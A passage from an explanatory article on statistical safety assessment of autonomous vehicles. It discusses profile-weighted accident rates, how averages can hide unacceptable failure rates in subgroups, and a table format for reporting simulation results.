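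Popov's (2025) companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes estimating each car's accident rate by weighting the fleet's rate in each condition by the share of miles the car drives in that condition. In the paper's example, one car drove 7 of its 100 miles in the worst condition and an identical car drove 45. Their expected accident rates per mile are 0.19% and 0.26%, and the fleet's average describes neither car.

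### What to state beside the overall rate

A safety claim can be that the failure rate is low on average or that it is low in every condition. Popov notes that the second, stricter claim requires a lot of testing in conditions that hardly ever occur, while using an average gives developers an incentive to improve only the common ones.

An average can also hide an unacceptable failure rate within a group. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train's detector must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock proposes checking the requirement within each group, using only that group's cells and rescaling their weights to sum to 1. For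 the company's vehicle on gravel, this gives a true rate of 0.225%, almost twice the overall rate.

The company could publish its result in this form:

| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Overall rate | 0.141% of runs, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.19% |
| Scope | One software version, in simulation |
| Assumed profile | The weight of every cell, with the sites and dates of the logs behind it |
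| Worst cell | Gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h: 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5% from 1,000 fresh runs |
| Cells without failures | 80 cells with 80% of use; any one of them could have a rate of up to 1.5% |
| Untested cells | None |

The company should list any untested cells with their combined weight and either count them as failing every time or exclude them from the ODD. Leaving them out of the sum would treat them as perfectly safe.

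The company needs to check the profile after release, and the table shows that it should watch for a rise in the bad cell's share of use. If the customer requires an overall failure rate of at most 0.2%, the company's estimate meets that limit only while that share is below about 1.7%.
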